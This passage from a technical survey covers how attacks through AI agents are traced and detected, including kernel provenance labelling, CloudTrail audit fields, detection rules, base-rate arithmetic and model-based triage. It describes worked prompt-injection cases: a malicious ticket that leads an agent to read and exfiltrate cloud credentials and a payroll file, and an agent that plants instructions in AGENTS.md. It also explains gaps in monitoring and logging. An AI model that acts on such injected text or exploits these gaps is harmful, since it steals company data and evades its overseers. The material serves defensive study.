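| A process receives a message | Socket | Process |

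A file's label belongs to its inode, the kernel's record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove the label. AgentLoupe stores the labels in eBPF maps, so neither the kernel nor the harness needs changes.

Suppose interaction 41 produced the script and the schedule entry, so both files have label 41. An hour later, the scheduler opens the entry and takes on the label. The shell it starts inherits the label, and so does the socket when the script connects. Every event record includes the number 41, so the analyst can use it to find the prompt and response behind the connection. The delay doesn't matter because passing on a label doesn't depend on timing.

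### What the AgentLoupe tests found

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe with Claude Code in two case studies. In one, the agent set up a scheduled job that later opened a connection within the test machine. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries over five model interactions and traced the connection back to the request for the script. As in AgentSight, a language model then assessed the trace. It rated the threat 5, the highest level that Bao and colleagues report, with a confidence of 0.95.

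The other case involved two sessions. In the first, the agent wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance on a project. In a later session, an agent read the file and, when given an ordinary request, ran a harmless test command that the user hadn't asked for. AgentLoupe recorded 126 log entries over five interactions and linked the sessions through the file. The ticket agent could have a similar problem if it saved notes for its next run after reading a malicious ticket.

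Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both links. The argument is convincing, but their experiments compared the two systems only on speed, and they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured how often AgentLoupe makes a false link or misses a true one. Measuring this would require a set of agent runs in which the true chain of causes is already known.

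### Too many labels

The scheduler in the example keeps label 41 after it starts the script. If the rules in the table applied without limits, every unrelated job the scheduler started afterwards would inherit the label. Those jobs would write files, and other programs would open them. After a while, much of the machine would appear to descend from interaction 41, and the label would be useless to an analyst. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion.

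AgentLoupe limits how far labels spread. Each independent prompt gets a new label. If the session has already picked up an old label, for instance by opening `AGENTS.md`, AgentLoupe links the two labels instead of merging them. It also prevents older labels from replacing newer ones and blocks labels from other sessions. Blocked transfers remain in the log as links, so an analyst can still follow them. Operators can also make labels expire after a set time or exclude known sources of noise.

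If labels expire after a day, a job that runs once a week can no longer be linked to the agent. The rule for opening files can create false links, because a process takes on the label even if it never reads the contents. Bao and colleagues concede that dependency explosion remains a risk.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels without reading any prompts. The operator names the agent's main process, and everything that process influences gets the same label. The label can show that an agent was involved but not which prompt was responsible, and the method still works when the plain text is unavailable. Agent-Warden labels a process only after it has successfully read data from a labeled file, which is stricter than AgentLoupe's rule. But when a labeled child process ends, its parent gets the label whether or not it used the child's output. Cui and colleagues chose this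 rule to keep track of short-lived processes, and accept that it produces some false links.

In Cui and colleagues' test, an independent program read a file that an agent's script had written and renamed. Agent-Warden reconstructed the connection in all 30 runs, with each of two ways of storing the marks and on each of two types of processor. The test followed a prepared script, so it confirms that the rules work as designed but doesn't show how far marks spread on a busy machine. In the run they plot over time, the program read the file tens of seconds after the agent had finished, a much shorter delay than there would be with an overnight job.

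Agent-Warden can store a file's mark with the kernel's in-memory record of the file. The mark then disappears when the machine restarts or when the kernel drops that record to free memory, which could well happen to a file that no program touches overnight. AgentLoupe's maps are also in kernel memory, so a restart clears them unless something saves and restores them.

Both systems also track activity only within a single machine. In step 5, AgentLoupe can label the socket through which the ticket agent contacts the cloud's storage API, but the request doesn't carry the label. If the agent saved a script to the storage bucket and a pod on another machine ran it, that pod's events would not have the agent's label.

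## What cloud logs record, and how an action is traced to an agent

In step 5 of the ticket example, a sensor on the agent's machine detects only another encrypted connection. The provider's audit log is the dependable record of which file the agent read from the storage bucket and under which identity.

### Actions beyond a sensor's reach

Programs often keep a connection to a cloud service open and reuse it, so a single connection event may represent one request or thousands. A probe on the encryption library could recover the requests, but only on machines where the customer can install a sensor.

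Many actions take place elsewhere. With AWS Lambda, a customer uploads a function and AWS runs it on demand, on machines whose kernel the customer can't reach. Hosted software, such as an online ticketing system, runs on its vendor's servers. With managed agent services, the agent itself runs on the provider's machines. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, for example, can host an agent and supply it with a browser and a tool for running code. If the software company moved its ticket agent there, its own sensors would miss steps 3 and 4 as well as step 5.

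### CloudTrail's defaults and delays

AWS's audit log is called CloudTrail. It sorts most calls into three kinds, with different defaults:

- Management events are calls to the control plane, such as creating a bucket or changing permissions. CloudTrail records them automatically, and customers can look through the last 90 days without setting anything up.
- Data events are calls to the data plane, such as reading an object or running a function. AWS's *Logging data events* states that CloudTrail leaves them out by default and charges extra for them.
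- Network activity events are calls that pass through a private endpoint, a direct link between the customer's cloud network and an AWS service. They are off by default too, according to AWS's *Logging network activity events*.

Step 5 is a data event, so with default settings the company would have no CloudTrail record that its agent read the files. The same applies to much of what an agent does on AgentCore, because AWS lists the service's browser, code interpreter, gateway and memory among the resources with data events.

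The reason for the default is volume. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* gives a price of $0.10 per 100,000 data events, so logging a bucket that receives a billion requests a month would add about $1,000 to the bill each month. A customer can reduce the cost by logging only certain buckets or leaving out frequent calls of little interest. For the ticket agent, it would make sense to log every read of the bucket that holds other company files, even if the company logs nothing else.

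The records also arrive late. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes, which AWS doesn't guarantee. AWS's guide to storage logs describes the same delay as "up to" about five minutes, a stronger claim, since an average allows for much later arrivals. The record format also has a field to explain delayed delivery. Tracebit, a security vendor that relies on these log files, measured the delay and found AWS's average accurate. If the agent reads a file at 10:42:58, an analyst should expect the record at around 10:48. By then, an attacker who can take over an account in eight minutes, as in Sysdig's figure, would be more than halfway done.

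The log is hard for an agent to falsify because AWS writes it outside the pod, and customers can check whether anyone has altered a log file after delivery. An agent could still interfere if its role had permission to change the logging settings. The ticket agent's role shouldn't have that permission.

Google Cloud and Azure have similar defaults. Google Cloud always records administrative changes in its Admin Activity logs, but customers have to turn on Data Access logs for most services. Azure records management operations in its Activity Log, but it records reads of stored files only in resource logs, which it doesn't keep unless the customer sets up a destination for them. In all three clouds, a default setup would record the creation of the ticket agent's bucket but not the theft of its contents.

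### Cluster, network and model logs

The Kubernetes audit log records requests to the cluster's API. A policy file determines which requests it includes and whether it records their contents or only who requested what. Without a policy, Kubernetes logs no requests. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes, the customer also has to turn on delivery of the log. Elastic, a maker of security and search software, recommends combining the log with sensor events and CloudTrail to detect the use of credentials after a sensor has recorded their theft. The activity it suggests watching for includes reads of cluster secrets, requests for new tokens and the creation of privileged pods.

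None of the ticket agent's five steps would appear in the Kubernetes audit log. Opening the token file is an ordinary file access inside the pod, and the storage API belongs to AWS, not to the cluster. If the agent used its token to ask the cluster for other pods' secrets, the log would record the request.

Network flow logs record which addresses exchanged traffic and how many bytes passed between them. The byte count is useful for step 4, because the sensor's connection event doesn't show how much data `curl` sent. Flow logs are off by default on AWS, and each record is delivered only after the service has totaled the traffic over a window of up to ten minutes. The record may also contain the machine's address instead of the pod's, because Kubernetes networks often rewrite the source address of outgoing traffic.

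A DNS log records the domain names that programs look up, which helps identify the domain behind the IP address in the sensor's event. AWS customers have to turn this log on as well. Inside a cluster, pods usually send their lookups to a shared DNS service, which forwards them to the provider. The provider's log then shows the DNS service as the source of every lookup, so only the cluster's own DNS logs could connect a lookup to the ticket agent.

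Model-invocation logs come closest to showing what an agent intended. Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, can save each prompt and response if the customer turns on logging. The ticket agent's log would contain the malicious ticket and the model's request for the credential file. Unlike the harness's own trace, this log comes from the provider. However, it covers only models called through Bedrock, and it collects customers' private messages in one place.

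### One audit record, field by field

If the company had turned on data events for its bucket, step 5 might produce the record below. The values are invented, and the table leaves out some fields. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines the general fields, and *CloudTrail userIdentity element* covers the fields that describe the caller.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
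|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 2026-10-05T10:42:58Z | When AWS completed the request |
| `eventSource` | `s3.amazonaws.com` | The service, here Amazon's storage service S3 |
| `eventName` | `GetObject` | The action, reading one object |
| `eventCategory` | `Data` | A data event |
| `type` (caller) | `AssumedRole` | The caller used temporary credentials from a role |
| `arn` (caller) | `assumed-role/TicketAgentRole/eks-support-ticket-age-7f3c` (shortened) | The role, then the session name |
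| `accessKeyId` (caller) | `ASIAEXAMPLE41` | The public part of the temporary credentials |
| `creationDate` (session) | 2026-10-05T08:15:04Z | When AWS issued the credentials |
| `sourceIPAddress` | 198.51.100.7 | Where the request came from |
| `userAgent` | `aws-cli/2.31` | The software that sent the request |
| `requestParameters` | Bucket `company-files`, key `finance/payroll.csv` | The object requested |
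| `responseElements` | `null` | Always empty for reads |
| `bytesTransferredOut` | 48211 | Size of the data returned |
| `errorCode` | (absent) | The request succeeded |

The object's name is the most informative entry, and no kernel event contains it. It could show, for example, that a support agent read a payroll file, which the agent has no obvious reason to do. The record doesn't include the file's contents, though it can include how many bytes S3 returned. AWS warns that the matching figure for uploads is zero, so it can't be used to measure how much company data an agent wrote to a bucket.

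The identity fields identify only a role and a session, which began two and a half hours before the agent read the malicious ticket. The agent's routine reads of attachments that morning could therefore have the same role, session name and access key. The address in this record belongs to a gateway that all the company's pods share. The `userAgent` field, which is unrelated to AI agents, contains the calling software's description of itself, so it's only a hint.

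### Agents with borrowed identities

The ticket agent has its own role, but a coding agent on a developer's laptop often uses whatever credentials the developer has set up. If those are for her everyday role, CloudTrail records `DeveloperRole` and her session name whether she or the agent deleted a bucket. AWS notes that developers may even let agents use their administrator roles, which have broad permissions on the assumption that a person is exercising judgment. Roles shared by several applications cause a similar problem, because the role in a record doesn't show which application acted.

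The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own role. AWS also suggests tagging these roles, for example with `Usage` set to `Agent`, so that a security team can list them all. Microsoft took the idea further in 2025 with Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in a company's directory, alongside those of employees.

A separate role still doesn't show which task an agent was working on. To record that, software can start a new session by calling `AssumeRole`, the AWS operation that issues temporary credentials for a role. The caller chooses a session name and can attach tags, such as `AccessType` set to `AI`. It can also set a source identity, which names the original user. Red Canary, a security company, traced a source identity through several changes of role and reports that it also appears in the records of later calls, so an investigator doesn't need to follow the access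 keys.

AWS recommends that custom agents obtain fresh credentials for each tool call, with only the permissions the tool needs. The recommendation is meant to limit damage, but it would also make actions easier to trace. If the harness started a session named after the ticket for every tool call, each call would have its own access key, and investigators could trace the payroll read to the malicious ticket. This benefit is lost if the agent's shell commands can still use the pod's general credentials. Tracing actions this way also depends on the software setting session names and tags correctly.

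### Fields that mark calls made by agents

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting harnesses to tool servers. In late 2025 AWS launched a preview of its own MCP servers, which let agents call AWS services. The server signs in with the user's credentials but marks each call it makes, so the `invokedBy` field in the CloudTrail record contains the server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. If a developer and her coding agent share a role, investigators can use this field to tell their actions apart.

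AWS also introduced two condition keys, which permission rules can check to distinguish calls made through these servers. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true for any such call, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` gives the server's name. AWS adds both, so the caller can't forge them. A company that runs its own MCP server has to build something equivalent from session tags and trust that nobody has changed the server's code.

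These marks have three weaknesses:

- A trail with default settings doesn't capture the marked calls, because AWS classifies them as data events.
- The server's name also replaces the caller's network address and software in the record, so an investigator has to find those elsewhere.
- The marks apply only to calls through the MCP server. If an agent has a shell and calls AWS directly, as the ticket agent does in step 5, the record has no mark.

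The mark is therefore good evidence that a call came through an MCP server, but its absence doesn't show that a person made the call.

The server's own CloudTrail entries supply some of the missing details. For each tool call, they record the tool's name, a copy of the arguments, the response, the caller's address and an MCP session number. Each entry is nearly the same as the tool call in the harness's log, so the two are easy to compare. However, CloudTrail drops a prefix from the tool names, so `aws___retrieve_skill` in the harness's log becomes `retrieve_skill` in CloudTrail, and a search there for the full name finds nothing.

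Other fields help trace actions in services where the customer has no sensor. For a call made by a Lambda function, `inScopeOf` can identify the function that received the credentials. If an outside vendor's product acts in the customer's account under temporary delegated access, the new field `invokedByDelegate` gives the vendor's account number but doesn't show whether the vendor used a person, a script or an AI agent.

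### From the process to the API call

The kernel events and the audit record in the ticket example have no identifier in common, because AWS does not track process IDs and the kernel does not track cloud sessions. An investigator has to connect the two through the pod and its credentials.

Mitiga's *EKS Role Unchaining* (2024) shows how to trace an AWS call back to a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes. The method uses the `AssumeRole` event that CloudTrail records when AWS issues credentials to the pod. That event contains the new access key's ID, which reappears in later calls. If the pod gets its credentials through EKS Pod Identity, the event also has tags for the cluster, namespace, service account and pod. AWS lists six tags in all, including the pod's unique ID, which identifies the pod more reliably than its name because a replacement pod may have the same name.

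Starting from the kernel event, the whole join works as follows:

1. The sensor records that process 48292, running the program `aws`, connected to the storage service at 10:42:57.6. It has already matched the process's cgroup to the pod `ticket-agent`.
2. The investigator searches CloudTrail for `AssumeRole` events tagged with that pod's unique ID. One from 08:15:04 gives the access key ID `ASIAEXAMPLE41`.
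3. A search for this key finds several hundred API calls, because the agent has been fetching attachments all morning.
4. One of them, the read of `payroll.csv`, finished at 10:42:58, just after process 48292 connected.

The investigator can then use the harness's log to find the tool call that started process 48292, and from there the model's response and the ticket.

The second and third steps use exact identifiers, but the fourth depends on time. CloudTrail records when AWS completed the request, to the second and by an AWS machine's clock, while the sensor records when a connection started, by the clock of the pod's machine. If two programs in the pod called the storage service in the same second, the times wouldn't show which one read the payroll file. Wong and Chen's warning about joining records by time alone applies here too.

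It should be possible in principle to match an audit record exactly to the process that made the request. AWS services give each request an ID, return it to the caller and include it in the audit record. A probe on the program's encryption library could copy the ID from the response and record which process received it, if the probe supports that library. The investigator could then match the IDs without using the pod or the session.

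### Where the join breaks

IAM Roles for Service Accounts, the older way to give pods credentials, provides less detail. According to Mitiga, the CloudTrail event contains only the namespace, the service account and a reference to the cluster's identity provider. If ten copies of the ticket agent share a service account, the investigator can narrow the payroll read to those ten pods but must use timing to choose among them.

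Pod Identity can lose the same detail if an operator tightens a pod's permissions. AWS lets operators attach a session policy that gives a pod fewer permissions than its role has, but requires them to turn off session tags to do so. A policy that kept the ticket agent out of the finance folder would be useful, but it would also remove the pod's name from the `AssumeRole` event. The session name may still help identify the pod. In an example from Datadog Security Labs, it appears to contain shortened forms of the cluster and pod names.

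A change of role also makes an action harder to trace, because each new role comes with a new access key and the investigator has to find another `AssumeRole` event and repeat the search. Pod Identity's tags carry over to the new session, which makes this easier. Pods that share their host's network are harder to trace because they can reach the machine's own credentials. Calls made with those credentials appear under the machine's role, which all such pods on the machine share.

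Sometimes an API record has no matching process. If the ticket agent sent the pod's temporary credentials to the outside address in step 4, someone else could use them from another machine. CloudTrail would attribute those calls to the ticket agent's session, but the pod's sensor would not record them. The unfamiliar source address would be the best evidence of theft. A kernel event could also be missing because the sensor's buffer was full, so an investigator should check the sensor's count of lost events before concluding that the credentials have left the pod.

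The sensor may also record a connection to the storage service that has no matching call in CloudTrail. Most likely the company hasn't turned on data events for that bucket. The agent may instead have used credentials for someone else's account to copy data into a bucket outside the company, in which case the storage record belongs to that account's owner. If the traffic went through the company's private endpoint, a network activity event could reveal the copying.

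CloudTrail doesn't deliver events in order, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, so the record of an API call may arrive before the `AssumeRole` event for its credentials. A program that joins these records should keep unmatched calls and try again, or it will fail to trace some calls to a pod. It also needs to store `AssumeRole` events for at least as long as the credentials remain valid. AWS also says that the access key ID may be missing or empty, in which case the program has to fall back on the role and session name.

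### Defence that relies only on logs

Mitiga sells a system that uses cloud logs to detect and contain attacks, without sensors in the workloads. In Help Net Security's *Mitiga unveils Agentic Runtime Security for cloud, SaaS, identity, and AI protection*, the company's technology chief, Ofer Maor, argues that modern attacks take place largely outside the workload, although most people think of runtime security as a program inside it. Customers of cloud and hosted services have no operating system to monitor and, unlike an investigator with a laptop, no disk or memory to copy. According to the announcement, their defence therefore depends entirely on the platform's audit logs.

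That argument holds for the services it describes. If the ticket agent ran on a managed platform and used hosted tools, a sensor would not help, but a log-based system could still detect the payroll read. It could also combine records from several services to show, for example, that the same agent had exported contacts from a sales system an hour earlier.

Dependence on logs is also the main limit of Mitiga's approach. The provider decides which fields exist, and the customer decides which records to pay for, so a log-based system can't detect a read of `payroll.csv` if nobody turned on data events for the bucket. It also can't detect the first four steps of the ticket example from CloudTrail, because opening the token file and sending data to an outside address aren't AWS calls. An eBPF sensor in the pod could have raised an alarm when `cat` opened the credential file, 51 seconds before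 the payroll read.

Mitiga says it detects attacks in real time, but the announcement includes no measurements of speed or accuracy. A system that reads CloudTrail's log files must wait about five minutes on average before starting its analysis. AWS points out that an agent can make thousands of API calls in seconds, so the ticket agent could have copied the whole finance folder by then. Mitiga's system can respond by revoking sessions or blocking further calls, which limits later damage but can't undo a read that AWS completed before writing the record.

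## Telling unwanted behaviour from normal work

The attack on the ticket agent leaves records of an opened file, a connection and an API call, but all three also occur during normal work. Detection software has to pick out the records that deserve an analyst's attention. It can apply fixed rules, compare activity with a learned baseline, look for sequences of events across several sources, or have a language model review what the other methods flag.

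### A fixed rule for the credential read

A fixed rule takes a single event and compares its fields with conditions that someone wrote in advance. If all of them match, the rule raises an alert. Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues (2025), in *eBPF-PATROL*, give the example of a rule that matches whenever a program in any container opens `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps its password hashes. Few programs in a container have any business with that file, so the path alone is enough. The ticket agent's token file needs a more careful rule, since healthy programs open it too:

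```
when a program opens a file for reading:
    if  the pod is "ticket-agent"
    and the file is the pod's cloud token file
    and the program is not one of [ticket-harness, aws]
    then raise an alert with the time, the program and its parent processes
```

The list contains the harness and `aws`, Amazon's command-line program, because both need the token to fetch attachments. The rule fires at 10:42:07, when `cat` opens the file, and the analyst can see that it fired because `cat` is not on the list.

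It will also fire when an engineer prints the file to investigate a fault. If an update renames the harness, it will fire every time the harness fetches credentials. It will not fire when `aws` opens the token for the payroll read in step 5, because that file access looks the same as one for an attachment.

Small tests reveal little about how often such errors happen. Ghimire and colleagues tested their rules against four kinds of attack. The rules detected all four, with one false alarm from a harmless diagnostic script. The researchers explain that the other rules raised no false alarms because no harmless activity in the test matched them.

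Elastic offers ready-made rules that detect AI tools accessing sensitive files and programs reading a service account token in a container. It recommends keeping such rules on even when the parent process is an approved agent. For noisier rules, such as those for package installs, it recommends tuning by process ancestry and the machine's role.

### Default rules fire on every agent session

Rules written for servers can be useless on agents. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, each in its own container. Some sessions used unmodified tools, while others included a tampered tool, a file with hidden instructions or a harmful request from the user. The attack had a visible effect in 1,358 sessions. They recorded the sessions with `strace`, a debugging tool, but an eBPF sensor could collect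 the same system calls.

King and colleagues then tested these recordings against every default Falco rule they could check. The rule on reading sensitive files fired in every session, harmless or malicious, and the rule on unexpected shells fired in 99.3 per cent of harmless sessions and 99.2 per cent of malicious ones. A new shell is suspicious on a server, but Claude Code starts one whenever it runs a command. Ordinary library code also opens files such as `/etc/passwd`, which the default rules count as sensitive.

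Counting how many different Falco rules fired in a session hardly helped to identify malicious sessions. King and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious session above a random one without a successful attack. The rule count scored 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. This result applies only to Falco's default rules, which operators normally adjust to their own workloads, but a company that installs Falco next to an agent starts with those defaults.

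### Baselines need repetition

A learned baseline flags activity that differs too much from a record of past activity. The idea goes back to the 1990s, when researchers described a program's normal behaviour by the short sequences of system calls it usually makes. This approach suits services that do repetitive work. A web server opens the same files and queries the same database all day, so starting a shell or opening an unfamiliar file stands out.

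An agent's work changes with each request. One ticket might lead the ticket agent to unpack an archive and the next to convert a spreadsheet, with different programs and files each time. A baseline strict enough to detect the attack would also flag much of this ordinary work, and a looser one would miss the attack. Any unwanted behaviour during the learning period would also become part of the baseline.

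Simple counts show how closely the two kinds of session can resemble each other. King and colleagues compared 1,225 harmless sessions with the 1,358 malicious ones:

| Count per session | Harmless, median | Malicious, median | Harmless, 99th percentile | Malicious, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs started | 7 | 7 | 63 | 23,453 |
| Files opened | 633 | 674 | 7,652 | 235,186 |
| Connection attempts | 29 | 31 | 259 | 93,907 |
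| Different outside addresses | 11 | 11 | 40 | 41 |

The typical malicious session looks like the typical harmless one. The huge values in the malicious group probably come from attacks meant to exhaust the machine's resources. A limit on program starts would catch those attacks but miss one that runs `cat` once to read a token file.

A detector can also perform worse when the harness changes. When King and colleagues tested their detectors on 592 sessions from a different model and harness, one averaged an AUROC of only 0.66, while three others stayed above 0.84. The main cause of the low score was a feature that counted files in the temporary directory. Claude Code always writes there, but the other harness wrote nothing there in 57 per cent of sessions.

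### What stays stable in an agent's work

Some parts of an agent's behaviour vary much less than its commands. The ticket agent should only need to contact the model service, the ticketing system and AWS, however odd a ticket is. After a few weeks of observation, a connection to 203.0.113.20 would be a clear exception. Looking for new destinations works less well for a research agent that browses the web, because visiting them is part of its job.

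Credential use is worth monitoring for any agent, because use from an unfamiliar address suggests theft. Elastic has rules that detect when an access token is used from several addresses and when an identity first looks up its own details in AWS. Attackers often do this lookup after stealing a credential.

The kinds of file an agent reads can also stay the same when the file names change. Every attachment is new, but all of them might be in the same folder of the bucket. A baseline of the folders the agent normally reads from would then flag `finance/payroll.csv` without anyone having to define "objects that no summary needs".

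The order of tool calls may also be predictable if the agent follows a fixed workflow. A normal run of the ticket agent would fetch a ticket, perhaps open an attachment, and save a summary, but a general coding agent has no comparable routine. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that summarises an agent's usual sequences of tool calls and looks for calls that are out of order or don't make sense together.

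### Sequences joined across sources

A sequence rule searches joined records from several sources for certain events in a set order and within a set time. For the ticket agent, it could require an unexpected read of the token file, then a connection from the same pod to a new destination, then a read outside the attachments folder with the pod's credentials, all within ten minutes. An engineer who only prints the token file wouldn't trigger it.

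A sequence rule usually errs by missing an attack, because it needs every event. The sensor may have lost the connection event because its buffer was full, or the company may not have paid for data events. If each of the three records is available 90 per cent of the time, and the gaps are independent, all three are available only 73 per cent of the time. Elastic considers sequences useful but easier to evade than an alert on a single outcome, such as access to credentials.

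Waiting for the CloudTrail record also delays the alert by about five minutes. It would be better to raise the alert at 10:42:31, when `curl` connects, and add the API call to it later.

King and colleagues' results support combining sources, although their detectors used totals per session rather than the order of events. They trained XGBoost, a common machine-learning method, on everything except one family of attacks and tested it on that family. Average AUROC across all the families was 0.70 with evidence from prompts and tool calls, 0.75 with system calls and 0.85 with both. For attacks in which a tampered tool secretly copied credentials to a log, the average over ten detectors was 0.59 using the agent's text and 0.98 using system calls. For false references planted in documents, it was 0.91 using the text and 0.70 using system calls.

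Their highest score on unfamiliar attacks, 0.92, came from a small language model trained on summaries of system calls alone. The score fell to 0.76 when they replaced most addresses and temporary file names with placeholders and retrained the model. Much of the original score therefore depended on details that may differ outside the test.

### Ten bad events in ten million

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in "The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection" (2000). *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) re-examines his paper.

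Let p be the share of events that are bad. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of bad events that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. Out of all events, a share of p·TPR are then true alarms and (1 − p)·FPR are false ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

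Suppose the company's sensors record 10 million events a day and 10 of them are bad. A detector with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.0001 finds 9 of the bad events. It also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.0000009, or 9 false alarms a day.

| FPR | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
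|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 0.001 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.00001 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.0000009 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

According to the 2022 review, most machine-learning detectors still had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, and only rare exceptions reached one in a thousand. The top two rows of the table show these two rates.

The base rate problem also surprises people who know about it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that use a system's own legitimate programs. It produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, and they later identified the base rate as the cause. They preferred to have analysts sift through the extra alerts, because a much stricter detector would miss more attacks.

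A precision figure from a benchmark holds only for the mix of harmless and malicious events in that benchmark. In *HIDBench* (2026), which tests language models on intrusion logs, the models averaged 89 per cent precision on one set of logs, with a false positive rate of 0.008 per cent. At that rate, 10 million harmless events would cause 800 false alarms. The balance between precision and false alarms got worse on more complex logs.

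### Counting incidents instead of events

Analysts investigate incidents, and one incident can include many events. Suppose the 10 million events come from 2,500 agent sessions of 4,000 events each, close to the average of about 3,500 in King and colleagues' recordings. If the 10 bad events belong to two attacks, one session in 1,250 is bad, compared with one event in a million. A detector that judges whole sessions and finds 90 per cent of attacks then needs an FPR of about 0.0007 for half its alarms to be real. That is 800 times the FPR required of a detector that judges single events.

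However, grouping does little if a single alert is enough to flag a session. With an FPR of 0.0001 per event and independent errors, a harmless session of 4,000 events has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The 1,000 false alarms would produce about 820 falsely flagged sessions. Requiring two different kinds of alert, such as an unexpected credential read and a new destination, would reduce that number much further. The reduction would be smaller than multiplying the two error rates suggests, because a single software update can cause both alerts.

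King and colleagues tested an XGBoost detector on 1,871 sessions with tool servers that had been, or could have been, tampered with. It found 86 per cent of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If two of 2,500 daily sessions were attacks, the detector would raise about 25 false alarms and one or two real ones a day, which a small team could review. This estimate is probably optimistic, because King and colleagues trained the detector on the same kinds of attack they tested it on and chose its threshold using the test data.

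### Triage by a language model

A triage model assesses an alert together with the surrounding events, and often the prompts and tool calls, as the second models in AgentSight and AgentLoupe do. It can use context that is hard to write into a rule, such as the fact that nobody had filed a ticket requesting anything from the finance folder. When it is wrong, it typically gives a convincing explanation for the wrong verdict. Bao and colleagues haven't yet measured how accurate AgentLoupe's verdicts are.

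*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for rogue agents, compares a model judge with a set of fixed patterns. The judge detected 95.4 per cent of rogue cases with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5.6 per cent, while the patterns detected 86 per cent with an FPR of 78 per cent. Since 8.1 per cent of the test cases were rogue, about 60 per cent of the judge's alarms would be real. *StepShield* calls the 8.1 per cent base rate realistic, but for an operator whose agents go wrong once in 1,000 runs, less than 2 per cent of the judge's alarms would be real at the same detection rate and FPR.

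A model is therefore more useful as a second stage. If the same judge reviewed the 1,009 alarms from the earlier example, about 9 real and 56 false alarms would remain, raising the share of real ones from 0.9 to 13 per cent. This estimate is again generous, because events that one detector has already misclassified are probably harder to judge than average.

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a combination of rules and model review in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. The rules check each action an agent is about to take, alone or together with earlier ones, and send suspicious actions to a model for review. Another model uses mistakes made by the rules and the reviewer to improve the rules and the reviewer's instructions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) similarly uses a model to judge only the actions that two earlier layers leave undecided.

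Zhang and colleagues replayed recordings of agents doing office tasks. The final test had 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe.

| Setup | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Model reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules select actions, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules select actions, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

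The tuned rules cut token use by 69 per cent and halved the false alarms, but missed ten unsafe runs that the full review detected. In five of those runs, the rules never sent the decisive action to the model. Two of those five actions were browser clicks, which the recordings identified only by number.

Results will probably be worse in practice. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which an automatic check and a model judge agreed, which leaves out the unclear cases. On a separate set of runs, the tuned system flagged 24.2 per cent of the safe ones. Even at 5.9 per cent, 2,500 safe sessions a day would produce nearly 150 false alarms.

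Vendors already sell tools that use language models to triage alerts. Elastic's Attack Discovery, for example, combines alerts from several machines into one account of an attack. Elastic demonstrated it on mock data based on public reports of the Hugging Face intrusion, so the demonstration doesn't show how accurate it would be on a live system.

### SecRespond: investigating after a break-in

Once triage has confirmed an attack, someone has to find out what else the attacker did and repair the damage. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents do this. They attacked ten cloud machines, for example by guessing a password and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. Each agent received a copy of a machine's disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to report on the intrusion, the machine's vulnerabilities and its configuration,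 and write a repair plan.

Only 30 to 40 per cent of the attackers' actions had triggered alerts. An agent had to find the others from the traces they left on the disk. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran 23 models in the same harness. Three language models graded the resulting reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts, and a human expert who graded a sample largely agreed with their grades.

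Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, with 79.0 per cent for detection and 65.7 per cent for planning repairs. These averages cover nine machines, because it refused to work on the tenth. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7 per cent for detection but only 36.0 per cent for planning. No model found and fixed everything on any machine. Newer models may do better, though progress between the tested versions was uneven.

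The agents tended to follow the alerts. On average, they scored 75.4 per cent for detecting malicious files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8 per cent for detecting the mechanisms that let an attacker return after a restart. Their repair plans often removed only the visible problem. In the ticket example, such a plan might delete a malicious script but leave the stolen cloud credentials valid.

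A conventional disk scanner did much worse, scoring 43.6 per cent for malicious files, processes and addresses and 2.1 per cent for those return mechanisms. Written procedures from a professional response team often helped the agents, raising GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine from 26 to 83 per cent. But they lowered GLM-5.1's detection score on another machine by 12 points, probably because the model stopped searching once it had covered the categories in the procedure.

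SecRespond tests ordinary break-ins on frozen disks, so its scores don't apply directly to live alerts about an AI agent. Its checkpoints concern problems that really existed, so the scores are also of little use for judging false alarms. The tendency to follow alerts is still a concern for triage, because a model that starts from the alerts may never look for the credential read if no rule fires on it.

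### Cost, delay and injected text

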